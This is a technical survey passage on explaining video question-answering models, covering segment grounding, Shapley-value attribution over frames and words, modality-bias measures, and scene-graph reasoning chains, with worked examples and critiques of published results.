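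*Equivariant and Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method so that the answer also has to change when the causal scene does. The new version, EIGV, blends two training examples. If it mixes 70% of a girl riding a horse with 30% of a man surfing, it mixes the questions in the same proportions, and the correct answer becomes 70% "ride" and 30% "surf". It blends the remaining segments in an unrelated proportion, so only the causal segments reliably indicate the right mixture. Another loss term keeps the model's internal representation of the answer similar when random segments replace the background, and makes it differ when they replace the causal scene or when the question changes.

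On NExT-QA, EIGV improved the accuracy of two existing VideoQA models, but simply blending whole videos, without selecting any segments, achieved about half of the gain or more:

| Model | Original | Blending whole videos | EIGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGA | 50.0% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| MSPAN | 50.7% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

IGV, with its own underlying model, scored 51.3%. These results suggest that selecting segments helps a model answer, but a model can become more accurate without selecting the segments a person would choose or the ones it depends on most.

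The two methods also differ in how closely the selection is tied to the answer. IGV computes the answer from only the selected segments and the question, so the selection is always enough to produce the answer. However, the network that selects the segments sees the whole video, so its choice could itself carry information about the answer. EIGV trains its answering model on videos that contain both the selected segments and the rest, so only the training discourages the rest from influencing the answer.

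The evidence that EIGV selects the right segments consists of a few illustrated examples. In one, a dog swims throughout the video, but the model selects only part of the swimming. Li and colleagues call this selection insufficient, although a short stretch may be all the model needs. Hiding the selected part and asking the question again would show whether the model could answer equally well from the rest.

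## Shapley values for frames and words

The effect of masking frames 5–6 of the cup-and-door clip depends on what else is masked. The probability of the right answer falls by 0.06 if frames 7–8 stay visible and by 0.48 if they don't. A Shapley value accounts for both cases by averaging a part's marginal contribution over all orders in which the parts of the input could be added.

### Dividing the credit

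Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for games in which several players earn a reward together. In an explanation of a model, the players are parts of the input, a coalition is a set of parts that the model receives, and the payoff $v$ is the score of an answer. With $n$ players, the value of player $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{P}\bigl[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $P$, and $P_i$ is the coalition of players that come before $i$ in that order.

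The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that has all of the following four properties. The values add up to the difference between the payoff with all players and the payoff with none (efficiency). Two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value (symmetry). A player that never adds anything gets zero (null player). If the payoff is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for those scores (linearity).

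Frames 1–4 of the cup-and-door clip never change the probability, so they get zero and the calculation can leave them out. That leaves two players and two possible orders:

| Order | Frames 5–6 add | Frames 7–8 add |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6, then 7–8 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 7–8, then 5–6 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The two values sum to the 0.50 that the video adds. Removing one pair at a time gives only 0.06 and 0.02, because this measures what each pair contributes when added last.

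However, the average hides a difference that removing a pair would reveal. Suppose a different model needs both pairs, so that either pair alone leaves the probability at 0.40 and the two together raise it to 0.90. Each pair then gets a Shapley value of 0.25, close to the original model's 0.27 and 0.23, even though either pair is enough for the original model. Removing either pair would lower the new model's probability by 0.50, so it makes sense to report both the Shapley values and the effect of removal.

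### Frames in action recognition

In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen (2020) computed Shapley values for the frames given to action classifiers, which choose among the 174 actions in Something-Something-V2 and receive no question. They used models that accept clips of different lengths, so they could leave frames out instead of replacing them with black or substituted frames. If a model required a fixed number of frames, they built a new one from small networks for one frame, two frames and so on up to eight, and averaged the results. In that case, the values explain the rebuilt model, which may behave differently from the original.

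In a clip of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley values were highest for the frame with the open cupboard and the frame in which the door had just closed. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted only the open cupboard. The correlation between Shapley values and Grad-CAM was 0.56 for TRN, a classifier that models relations between frames, and 0.89 for TSN, which combines separate scores for each frame. Shapley values probably differ most from gradient-based methods when a frame's effect depends on which other frames are present.

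Price and Damen also found that, on average, four of the eight frames lowered TRN's score for the correct action. Discarding the four frames with the lowest Shapley values raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM's ranking and 7% for integrated gradients. A user could not obtain this gain in practice, because the ranking requires the correct label. The test also favours Shapley values because both they and the test results are based on scores for shortened clips.

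A 49-frame video has more than $10^{14}$ coalitions, but Price and Damen approximated the frames' Shapley values with about 49,000 evaluations. On 16-frame clips, estimates from less than 19% of the coalitions had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact values. Each evaluation took little compute because they reran only the module that combines the frames. A video language model requires more compute because the large language model has to run again for every coalition.

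### Frames and words as players

A VideoQA model also receives text, so the words can be players too. *MM-SHAP* (2022) used Shapley values to divide credit between an image's patches and the accompanying words. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that text contributed more than images in every model and task they tested. Images contributed more when the models generated explanations than when they generated answers, especially when the explanation was a chain of thought.

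Pollard and Wray extended the approach to multiple-choice VideoQA. Each frame is a player, as is each word, number or punctuation mark in the question and answer options. They replace missing frames with black ones and leave missing words blank. The payoff is the logit of the correct option letter, its score before the softmax. An exact calculation would be far too slow, so they estimate the values from 5,000 sampled coalitions per question.

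They then combine the values into two measures for each modality, or type of input: video ($V$), question ($Q$) and answer options ($A$). Modality Contribution (MC) is a modality's share of the total, ignoring signs:

$$\mathrm{MC}_V=\frac{\sum_{i\in V}|\varphi_i|}{\sum_i|\varphi_i|}$$

Per-Feature Contribution (PFC) uses the average size of a value in each modality instead of the sum:

$$\mathrm{PFC}_V=\frac{M_V}{M_V+M_Q+M_A},\qquad M_V=\frac{1}{n_V}\sum_{i\in V}|\varphi_i|$$

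where $n_V$ is the number of frames. Suppose two frames have values of 0.3 and −0.1, one question word has 0.2, and two option words have 0.5 and −0.1. The sums of absolute values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so the Modality Contributions are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the Per-Feature Contributions are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43.

Pollard and Wray tested six models: FrozenBiLM, InternVideo, VideoLLaMA2, LLaVA-Video, LongVA and VideoLLaMA3. They used small subsets of four datasets, with 50 questions from EgoSchema and 60 each from HD-EPIC, MVBench and LVBench. EgoSchema has three-minute first-person videos and questions intended to require the whole video. HD-EPIC has first-person kitchen videos, MVBench has short clips, and LVBench has videos about an hour long. Even with these subsets, the experiments took about 7,200 hours of GPU time.

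The results for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema show how the measures relate to accuracy. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly, and the last column gives the change in accuracy when the researchers masked a whole modality.

| Input | Average number of players | Modality Contribution | Per-Feature Contribution | Change in accuracy when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
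| Question | 24 | 0.15 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Answer options | 109 | 0.70 | 0.48 | −0.58 |

Pollard and Wray treat one-third as a balanced contribution and conclude that models under-use video. Most of their other results are similar, except that VideoLLaMA3 had much higher Modality Contributions for video. They also observe that the task often reduces to distinguishing between the answer options.

### Video against subtitles

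An earlier measure is simpler but compares different inputs. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, wanted to know whether questions about videos with speech or sound require both the pictures and the text that accompanies them. They ran GPT-4 Turbo three times on each question, with the video alone, with the subtitles alone and with both. The question and the answer options were always present. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Modality Importance Score of the video is

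$$\mathrm{MIS}_{\text{video}}=\operatorname{correct}(\text{both})-\operatorname{correct}(\text{subtitles})$$

The score for subtitles subtracts the result for the video alone. Each score can only be −1, 0 or 1 and applies to a whole modality, not to single frames or words. The table gives the percentage of questions with each pattern of results. AVQA has no subtitles, so the researchers used written labels of its sounds instead.

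| Pattern | TVQA | LifeQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all three runs | 35.1 | 36.3 | 78.5 |
| Correct with video alone but not with subtitles alone | 33.9 | 33.6 | 11.7 |
| Correct with subtitles alone but not with video alone | 22.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Correct only with both | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong in all three runs | 7.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that very few questions require a model to combine video and subtitles. But the Modality Importance Score removes only one modality at a time, so it is zero whenever a model answers correctly with both, with video alone and with subtitles alone. In that case, the video and the subtitles may each contain the answer, or the model may be able to answer without either. A fourth run with neither would show which is true. The video and the subtitles would each get a Shapley value of 0.5 if the model answered that run incorrectly,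 and zero if it answered correctly.

GPT-4 Turbo's limited vision also affected the results. The researchers compared its answers with those of four people on 197 TVQA questions. Among the questions on which the people agreed, the model got 11 wrong every time. People could answer eight of these from the video but not from the subtitles. The study therefore probably underestimated the share of questions that depend on the video, at least for TVQA.

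The researchers also tested four other models on the TVQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo had sorted. On questions that depended on subtitles, replacing the subtitles with those of another clip lowered average accuracy from 85.9% to 34.2%, while replacing the video lowered it only to 84.2%. On questions that depended on video, replacing the video lowered average accuracy from 61.6% to 42.7%, while replacing the subtitles lowered it only to 60.6%. The models clearly used the video when a question required it, but they were less accurate on those questions even with the right video.

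### Why a low contribution need not mean under-use

The answer options have a high contribution in Pollard and Wray's study because, when they are blanked out, the model receives only letters and can't match any of them to an answer such as "she opens the door". LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell from 72% to 14% without the options, which is consistent with guessing among five options. Even a model that understood every clip perfectly would fail. The 58-point drop therefore shows that the task requires the options, but not that the model relies more on text than on video.

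Shapley values also depend on how the input is divided into players. Suppose a model picks the right letter only when it receives one particular frame and four particular words from the options. In every order, the payoff rises when the last of these five players is added, so each gets one-fifth of the credit. The video's Modality Contribution is then 0.20, although the model can't answer without it. If the analyst treated the four words as a single player, the contribution would be 0.50. A contribution of one-third is therefore not a neutral standard for balanced use.

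Dividing by the number of players doesn't solve this problem. If only one of the 64 frames in this example's clip is relevant, the average value of a frame is 1/64 of that frame's value. Per-Feature Contribution can therefore be very low for a model that finds and uses the right frame. Pollard and Wray report low values per frame for the models that take many frames, as one would expect if most frames are redundant or have little to do with the question.

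With black frames, LLaVA-Video scored 46% on EgoSchema, where guessing would score 20%. The model was 52 points above chance with the video and 26 without it, so half of its accuracy above chance depended on the video. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of 0.15 as the video's share.

The payoff is a logit, but the probabilities of the options depend only on the differences between logits. A frame that raised the logits of all five letters by 1 would get a positive Shapley value without changing any of the probabilities. Pollard and Wray repeated the analysis for the wrong letters, and LLaVA-Video's contributions on EgoSchema were nearly the same, at 0.17, 0.17 and 0.66. Some of the measured influence may therefore be a shift in all the logits together. Price and Damen avoided this problem in part of their work by using the difference between the scores of the correct and the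 predicted class. Because Shapley values are linear, the analyst can explain this difference by subtracting one set of values from the other.

A few of the models also performed so badly that their Shapley values are hard to interpret. FrozenBiLM scored 20% on EgoSchema with or without the video. Its Shapley values may accurately describe what affects its scores, but they can't show whether a competent model neglects video. *MM-SHAP* describes it as useful that such measures work even when a model fails a task completely, which makes it even more important to report accuracy alongside them.

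### Sampling noise over many frames

Sampled Shapley values contain errors, and taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. If a frame's true value is zero and the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate's average absolute value is about $0.8\sigma$. The sum is about $8\sigma$ for ten such frames and $144\sigma$ for 180. Noise can therefore make the video seem more important in models that receive many frames.

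The size of the errors depends on the sampling method. Pollard and Wray used a Monte Carlo method from SHAP, a software library for Shapley values, but did not specify which one. In the library's permutation method, the program goes through the players in a random order and then in reverse, which takes $2(n+1)$ evaluations for $n$ players. VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames and the 133 words of an average EgoSchema question and its options make 313 players, so each order and its reverse take 628 evaluations. If Pollard and Wray used this method, their 5,000 evaluations covered about eight random orders and their reverses, and measured each player's contribution about 16 times.

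Sixteen sampled orders may be far too few when many frames show the same evidence. Suppose that 30 nearly identical frames show the open door, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability by the full 0.50. Each frame's exact Shapley value is 0.50/30, or about 0.017. But in any single order, only the earliest of these frames gets credit. Sixteen orders can credit at most 16 frames, so at least 14 get an estimate of zero, even though all 30 are equally useful. Each credited frame gets at least 0.50/16, or about 0.031.

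This may explain why Pollard and Wray found that frames with almost the same content could get very different values, sometimes with opposite signs. By the symmetry property, two frames that add the same amount to every coalition must have the same exact value. Similar frames at different positions can still affect a model differently, so opposite signs don't prove that the sampling failed. But Price and Damen, who calculated exact values for an action classifier, found that replacing a frame with a close neighbour usually changed its value only slightly. Repeating the sampling with new random orders would show whether the opposite signs in the VideoQA study are stable.

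Pollard and Wray checked the sampling error only for FrozenBiLM, which receives ten frames. On the longest EgoSchema question, the error relative to estimates from 10,000 iterations had begun to level off by 5,000. A model with 180 frames has many more players and may need more samples. The table compares the six models on EgoSchema.

| Model | Frames | Video's Modality Contribution | Video's Per-Feature Contribution | Accuracy | Accuracy with black frames |
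|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 20% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 70% | 44% |

The video's Modality Contribution is twice as high for VideoLLaMA3 as for LLaVA-Video, yet both models lost 26 points when every frame was black. VideoLLaMA3's higher figure could partly reflect noise summed over nearly three times as many frames, but the number of frames can't be the whole explanation, because LongVA's figure is low. Such noise would mostly inflate the video's share, so it doesn't explain the low shares that Pollard and Wray report.

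The signs of the frame values contain some information. Masking only the frames with negative values, between 28% and 40% of all frames, raised VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 12 points on EgoSchema, 15 on HD-EPIC, 7 on MVBench and 12 on LVBench. If the signs were random, we would have little reason to expect a gain on all four datasets, although masking the same number of randomly chosen frames would be a useful control. Computing the values also requires the correct answer, as it did in Price and Damen's test. A frame may therefore get a positive value because it happens to raise the score of the right letter, even if it shows nothing relevant.

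Pollard and Wray suspect that the models often rely on irrelevant frames. They asked Gemini to rank the frames by importance to each question, and found almost no correlation with a ranking by the size of the Shapley values. For a question about a playing card, the frame that showed the card had a value close to zero. But Gemini's ranking measures plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a model that missed the card should give that frame a value near zero. Sampling errors could also scramble the Shapley ranking when many frames are similar.

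### Findings that hold without the Shapley values

The accuracy tests avoid the problems of sampling and absolute values, but they still use inputs that may be unlike any in the models' training data. They support Pollard and Wray's statement that the models need the video to perform best. On EgoSchema, LLaVA-Video answered 36 of the 50 questions correctly with the video and 23 without it. This difference is probably not due to chance, but 50 questions are too few to estimate it precisely.

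The tests also support the finding that models can often do without the question. Across the four datasets, masking the question never lowered LLaVA-Video's accuracy by more than 12 points, and it lowered VideoLLaMA3's by 6 to 8. LLaVA-Video's four-point gain on EgoSchema amounts to two extra correct answers and may mean nothing. The models may be choosing the option that best matches the video. For the cup-and-door clip, this would work if the other options were "she sits down" and "she washes the cup", because neither event occurs. If "she puts down the cup" were also an option, the model would need the question. A small drop in accuracy can therefore result from which wrong options are offered, even if the model can use the question.

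Pollard and Wray also changed the options, in one version replacing the wrong ones with those of another question. LLaVA-Video's accuracy on HD-EPIC rose from 35% to 77%, but it reached 79% with black frames. The new options were so easy to rule out from the text that the video no longer helped.

Other versions kept the original options and added 5, 10, 15 or 20 wrong ones from other questions. The Per-Feature Contributions of the video and the question rose, while that of the options fell. Part of this change would occur even if the model used the video exactly as before. Suppose that adding ten options to LLaVA-Video's five triples the number of option words, and the new words have almost no effect. The average value of an option word then falls to a third of its original level, and the video's Per-Feature Contribution rises from 0.16 to about 0.24.

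Masking gives better evidence that the extra options made the video more important, at least on EgoSchema. Adding ten options lowered LLaVA-Video's accuracy only from 72% to 68% when it had the video, but from 46% to 20% when the frames were black. Fewer lucky guesses would explain a drop only to about 37%, so the added options must also have made the text less useful on its own. VideoLLaMA3's loss from black frames also rose, from 26 to 40 points.

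The effect was less consistent on the other datasets. On LVBench, LLaVA-Video's loss from black frames rose from 7 to 17 points, but VideoLLaMA3's fell from 20 to 15. On HD-EPIC, LLaVA-Video scored only 12% with the ten added options and did no worse without the video. Adding options can therefore reduce shortcuts, but it can also make a task so hard that the test reveals little about how the model uses the video.

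Another way to reduce shortcuts is to ask open-ended questions, as Shaar recommends in *MovieRecapsQA* (2026). Pollard and Wray leave open-ended answers to future work. Shapley values for such answers would need a different payoff, such as the probability of a reference answer or of the words the model generated. The two payoffs could give different results, because a frame that makes the model's wrong answer more likely may make the reference answer less likely.

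## Reasoning chains over scene graphs

Heatmaps, masks and Shapley values can show which frames affected an answer, but not what the model recognised in them. A reasoning chain over a scene graph is more specific because its steps name objects and relations.

Researchers describe different kinds of systems as reasoning over a scene graph. Some networks attend to the nodes of a graph while they compute an answer, and the explanation is a set of attention weights. Other systems turn the graph into text and give it to a language model, which writes out its reasoning. A program can also search the graph one step at a time and return what it finds, and this is the only one of these methods in which the answer has to follow from the steps.

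### Building the graph

Older systems detect the objects in each frame and then classify the relation between each pair. As Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphThinker*, these systems can recognise only the objects and relations on a fixed list. Newer ones often ask a general vision-language model to describe the clip and convert the description into triples.

Pistilli, Peirone and Averta (2026), in *Learning to Evolve Scenes*, built 3.8 million graphs from first-person videos this way. Their pipeline takes five frames per second and gives them to the model Qwen3.5-9B one at a time. The model lists triples such as (camera wearer, holds, cup 1), with numbers to tell similar objects apart. A separate detector then looks for the objects in the frame, and the pipeline replaces the model's wording with entries from lists of 1,480 objects and 387 relations. Finally, a tracking network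 matches objects between frames so that the pipeline can merge the frame graphs. If $E_s$ is the set of relations in frame $s$, the merged graph for frames $t$ to $t+T$ has the relations

$$E_{t:t+T}=\bigcup_{s=t}^{t+T}E_s$$

It therefore contains every relation that the pipeline found at any point in that stretch.

Errors can enter at each stage. A single frame often can't show whether a door is opening or closing, so the model has to choose a verb based on the woman's posture and what people usually do with doors. If it chooses "opens" for one frame and "closes" for the next, the merged graph contains both relations. Tracking can also fail. In one of Pistilli and colleagues' examples, a crochet hook appears as several nodes because its bounding box changes so much as the hand moves, so a program that counted the hooks in this graph would give the wrong number.

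Other information is missing by design, because the prompt tells the model to leave out colour, size, clothing and any object that isn't part of an interaction. The resulting graph can't help answer a question about the colour of the cup, even if the video shows it clearly.

A list of triples also usually leaves out how certain the detector was. If a detector gives "opens" a probability of 0.55 and "closes" 0.45, the graph contains (woman, opens, door), just as it would if the probability of "opens" were 0.99. This is a bigger problem for chains that need several relations. If three relations are each right 90% of the time, independently, all three are right only 73% of the time.

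### Attention over the nodes

*Dynamic Multistep Reasoning based on Video Scene Graph for Video Question Answering* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds its graph from captions. An image captioning model describes each short segment of the video, a parser turns each sentence into a small graph, and the system merges identical nodes. A graph network then updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Because captions leave things out, the system also keeps a set of image features.

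The model starts with a vector $R^0$ that represents the question. At each step, an attention module called the Reader compares the current vector with all the node vectors and image features, here written as the rows of $K$, and returns a weighted mixture of them. A second module adds the result to the question vector:

$$V^{s-1}=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{R^{s-1}K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)K$$

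$$R^{s}=R^{s-1}+\operatorname{ReLU}(W_1V^{s-1}+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are trained parameters. The model chooses the number of steps, up to five, based only on the question. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors from all the steps and picks an answer from a fixed list.

The full model scored 41.6% on MSRVTT-QA, a dataset of open-ended questions about web videos. ClipBERT, an earlier VideoQA model, scored 37.4%.

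| Version | Accuracy on MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|
| ClipBERT | 37.4% |
| Image features only, one step | 38.5% |
| Image features and captions, one step | 39.0% |
| Image features and scene graph, one step | 39.5% |
| Image features and scene graph, three steps | 40.6% |
| Full model | 41.6% |

Replacing the captions with a graph made from them added only 0.5 points. The largest part of the gain, 2.1 points, came from taking several steps and combining their results. But no ablation tested several steps without a graph, so it's unclear whether the extra steps need one. The dataset may also favour captions, because a program generated its questions from human-written captions, which probably share some vocabulary with machine captions.

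Mao and colleagues also claim better interpretability, because a user can trace the Reader's attention back to the graph. Their evidence is a single example. The question is what a video shows besides old footage of a man, and the answer is "beach". Over three steps, the weight on the "beach" node appears to rise from 0.25 to 0.28 and then 0.29. The researchers interpret this as a gradually deeper understanding of the question, but the increase is only 0.04, and the example doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer after one step.

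For this question, the paper also includes a written chain that identifies the man, excludes the old footage and then finds the beach. The researchers wrote it to illustrate the reasoning the question requires. Sanders and colleagues describe the system as a chain-of-thought explanation, but the model itself writes no text. Its only trace is its attention weights, which may not explain the answer, as the dispute over attention in text models showed.

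Information can also reach the answer without passing through the highlighted node. The "beach" vector contains information from neighbouring nodes, the Reader can use image features as well as the graph, and the final average includes $R^0$, which the model computes before receiving anything from the video. The merging step that Mao and colleagues describe also doesn't record when a relation held, although they say their graph contains information about time. For the cup-and-door clip, this step could produce (woman, holds, cup) and (woman, opens, door) without showing which came first.

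### Video-of-Thought

In *Video-of-Thought* (2024), Fei, Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the chain. They first trained MotionEpic, a video language model that can take scene graphs as input and write them as output. Each node has a label, a bounding box and a feature vector, and extra edges link the same object from one frame to the next. The training data included about 10,000 videos with human-annotated graphs and 350,000 with graphs from an automatic parser. The trained model can write its own graph for a new video.

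To answer a question, the model goes through five prompts. The right-hand column below is an invented set of outputs for the cup-and-door clip.

| Step | What the model does | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the targets | Names the objects that the question involves | The woman, the cup |
| 2. Track them | Writes the part of the scene graph that follows the targets over time | Woman with cup in frames 1–4, woman with door in frames 5–6 |
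| 3. Analyse the actions | Interprets the tracked objects, their surroundings and relevant common sense | She puts the cup down to free her hand, then opens the door |
| 4. Score the options | Gives each option a score from 1 to 10, with a reason | "Opens the door" 9, "sits down" 2 |
| 5. Verify | Checks the best option against the video and the observations from step 3, and returns to step 4 if they conflict | No conflict |

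This procedure raised MotionEpic's accuracy on NExT-QA to 76.0%, from 72.2% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. On the dataset's questions about time, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.6%.

The final check seems to matter a great deal. Without any training on NExT-QA, the model scored 66.5% with the full procedure and 61.9% with an ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy fell to 62.0% when the researchers removed the check against the video, which erased almost all of the gain, and to 62.8% when they removed the check against common sense. Verification gives the model another chance to choose, so some of the gain might come from extra attempts rather than the scene graph. In a separate comparison using a different model, Video-LLaVA, adding scene-graph features to an ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 68.0%.

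The answer can also depend on something other than the tracked objects. The model still has the video when it scores the options, so it can ignore the graph it wrote. The prompts for steps 3 and 4 ask for common sense, which makes it easy for the model to add what usually happens. For example, nothing in the clip shows that the woman in the invented output put the cup down to free her hand. Because the same model does the tracking and the checking, it may well repeat a mistake instead of finding it.

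### When the graph lowers accuracy

*Bridging Vision Language Models and Symbolic Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Ma, Pathak and Wang, 2025) describes SG-VLM, a system that needs no training. SG-VLM prompts an existing vision-language model to list the objects in 16 frames and treats those that appear in at least 60% of the frames as the main objects. Separate networks locate the objects and estimate their depth, and the system uses this information to derive spatial relations such as "next to". The vision-language model then names the actions that connect the objects. To track longer actions, it writes a caption for the whole video and checks which frames contain the actions in the caption.

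Before answering, the model decides frame by frame whether each image is relevant to the question. It then receives the graphs for the relevant frames as text, along with the video frames. Ma and colleagues compared this version with several others on NExT-QA:

| Model | No graph | Graphs for all frames | Graphs for relevant frames | Object names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.5% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
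| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.4% | 75.9% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| InternVL-8B | 84.1% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| InternVL-14B | 86.0% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 85.1% |

Every model was most accurate without a graph. Another version, which added the graphs of neighbouring frames to those of the relevant ones, scored between 74.3% and 77.3%. Across the four models and three datasets, at least one graph version beat the plain model in only two of the 12 combinations, both with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to as much as 71.7% on iVQA, a dataset of short instructional clips, and by 0.1 points on ActivityNet-QA.

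Ma and colleagues nevertheless claim that scene graphs consistently improve reasoning about causes and time, but their results by question type support only part of this. The best graph version raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.5% on questions about what happens next, and from 77.2% to 80.1% on questions about what happens at the same time. No graph version improved on the plain model for "why" or "how" questions, which make up just over half of the test set.

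On NExT-QA, keeping only the object names worked better than any version with relations. The researchers conclude that the vision-language models name objects more reliably than actions and relations, and that graph quality is the main bottleneck. This is a serious problem for explanations, because a list of objects can't support a chain about who did what and in which order. For the cup-and-door clip, the names "woman", "cup" and "door" might help a model choose the right answer, but they don't show that the woman opened the door.

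### Graphs made from captions

GraphThinker uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B both to build the graph and to answer the question. The model first describes the video three times, dividing it into 5, 10 and 15 events. It converts the middle version into a graph in which each event $e_i$ has a start time, an end time and a set of triples. An edge runs from one event to another if the first ends no later than the second begins:

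$$(e_i,e_j)\in E \quad\text{if}\quad t_i^{\text{end}}\le t_j^{\text{start}}$$

The order of events therefore depends on the accuracy of the times in the captions. If each frame of the cup-and-door clip lasts one second, the woman puts down the cup from second 3 to second 4 and opens the door from second 4 to second 6, so the graph has an edge from the first event to the second. If the caption instead lists second 5 as the end of putting down the cup, the graph loses that edge and the information needed to answer the question.

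The model then revises the graph using the other two sets of captions. Its instructions are to remove contradictory actions, keep causes before their effects, and assume that an object's state continues unless a caption says that it ended. These rules can correct mistakes but also introduce new ones. If the captions leave out the moment when the woman puts down the cup, the revised graph could contain a false statement, with a time span, that she is still holding it while she opens the door.

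Cheng and colleagues tested the graphs on RexTime, a benchmark whose questions link events at different times. The model has to give an answer and the time span that supports it. The span score below is the average intersection over union, which is the time the model's span shares with the correct span, divided by the total time the two cover. For example, a span of seconds 12–14 within a correct span of seconds 10–17 scores 2/7, or 29%.

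| Input | Accuracy, no further training | Span score, no further training | Accuracy after training | Span score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 55.65% | 13.77% | 57.55% | 41.04% |
| Video and captions | 62.87% | 24.25% | 69.60% | 41.20% |
| Video and graph | 64.17% | 27.98% | 72.20% | 42.57% |

On the validation set, the graph raised accuracy by 8.52 points without further training, but captions alone raised it by 7.22. Most of the gain therefore came from describing the video in words, and the graph structure added less.

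The training in the last two columns uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and accurate time spans. Cheng and colleagues worried that the model would rely too heavily on the graph text and neglect the video, so they added a reward based on attention. If $a_{\text{video}}$ and $a_{\text{graph}}$ are the amounts of attention that the model's output tokens give to the video and to the graph, the reward is

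$$r=\frac{a_{\text{video}}}{a_{\text{video}}+a_{\text{graph}}}$$

The model receives the reward for attending to the video only when its answer and time span are already reasonably good. With the reward, the video's share of attention rose from 0.416 to 0.517, and validation accuracy rose from 72.20% to 73.72%. The higher accuracy suggests that the reward helped training. But the reward also makes attention weights less useful as an explanation, because it trains the model to give the video more attention whether or not the extra attention provides evidence for a particular answer.

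On the RexTime test set, the trained model answered 71.30% of the questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a time span with an intersection over union of at least 0.5 for only 30.75%. More than half of its correct answers therefore came with a poorly matching span. Such an answer may still depend on the right moment, but a user who looked up the cited span would often see something else or only part of the event.

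The graph helped more on the event-order test in VidHalluc, a benchmark of false statements that models make about videos. It raised accuracy from 67.50% to 75.33% without further training. On yes-or-no questions about actions, accuracy rose only from 50.46% to 50.92%, but it reached 66.04% after reinforcement learning on RexTime.

### Answering from the graph alone

In Video-of-Thought, SG-VLM and GraphThinker, the language model receives both the video and the graph. A correct answer doesn't show that the graph contained enough information, because the model could have taken the answer from the frames. Pistilli and colleagues removed this possibility in a test on EgoSchema by converting scene graphs sampled evenly from each video into text and giving the text to Qwen3.5-9B without the frames.

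| Input | Accuracy on EgoSchema |
|---|---|
| Question and options only | 38.2% |
| Scene graphs | 66.0% |
| Video frames | 72.8% |
| Video frames and scene graphs | 73.2% |

The frames added 34.6 points to the blind accuracy, and the graphs alone added 27.8, or 80% as much. The graphs therefore contained enough information to answer many of the questions, even though they left out colour, size and clothing. A model that receives only the graph can't use visual evidence that the graph leaves out, so an explanation in terms of the graph is more likely to be faithful.

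Still, the model might use only a few of the triples, or choose the option that best matches the objects they mention. It might also rely on the wording of the options, which alone was enough to answer 38.2% of the questions. The same model extracted the triples from the frames and answered the questions, so it may have worded the triples in a way that suits it, and another model might do less well with the same graphs.

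Adding the graphs to the frames raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. This could mean that the model already extracts the same information from the frames, or that it ignores the graph when it has frames. The graph-only model's success therefore doesn't show that a model that also has frames reasons over the graph in the same way.

### Running a program

A program can connect the reasoning steps exactly to the answer. The best-known example in video is a system for CLEVRER, a dataset that Yi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its computer-generated videos show simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, moving and colliding. In the system, one network detects the objects and their properties, another models their motion and collisions, and a third translates the question into a program. Ordinary code then runs the program on the list of objects and events to get the answer.

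Some CLEVRER questions are about what will happen next or what would have happened without a certain object. For these, the program has to run on events that the motion network predicts. The trace shows how the answer follows from those events, but not whether the predictions are right.

A program for the cup-and-door question could work like this:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the woman's actions | Holds cup (1–3), puts down cup (4), opens door (5–6) |
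| 2 | Find "puts down cup" | Frame 4 |
| 3 | Keep the actions that start after frame 4 | Opens door (5–6) |
| 4 | Return the earliest | Opens door |

If the question said "before", step 3 would keep the actions that end before frame 4, and the program would return "holds cup". If the graph doesn't contain the moment when she puts down the cup, step 2 finds nothing, so the failure is visible. A language model given the same incomplete graph might write a plausible answer instead.

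Other errors leave no visible sign. If a detector labels frames 5–6 as "closes door", the program returns the wrong answer through valid steps. If the graph omits an action between the cup and the door, the program returns "opens door" even though another action came first. The network that translates the question could also confuse "after" with "before", and the program would then correctly answer a different question.

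A correct trace explains how the system got from the scene graph to the answer, but not how it got from the pixels to the graph. The program cites frames 5–6, but the network that produced (woman, opens, door) may have relied on the open door in frames 7–8. Finding out would require a heatmap or masking test on that network.

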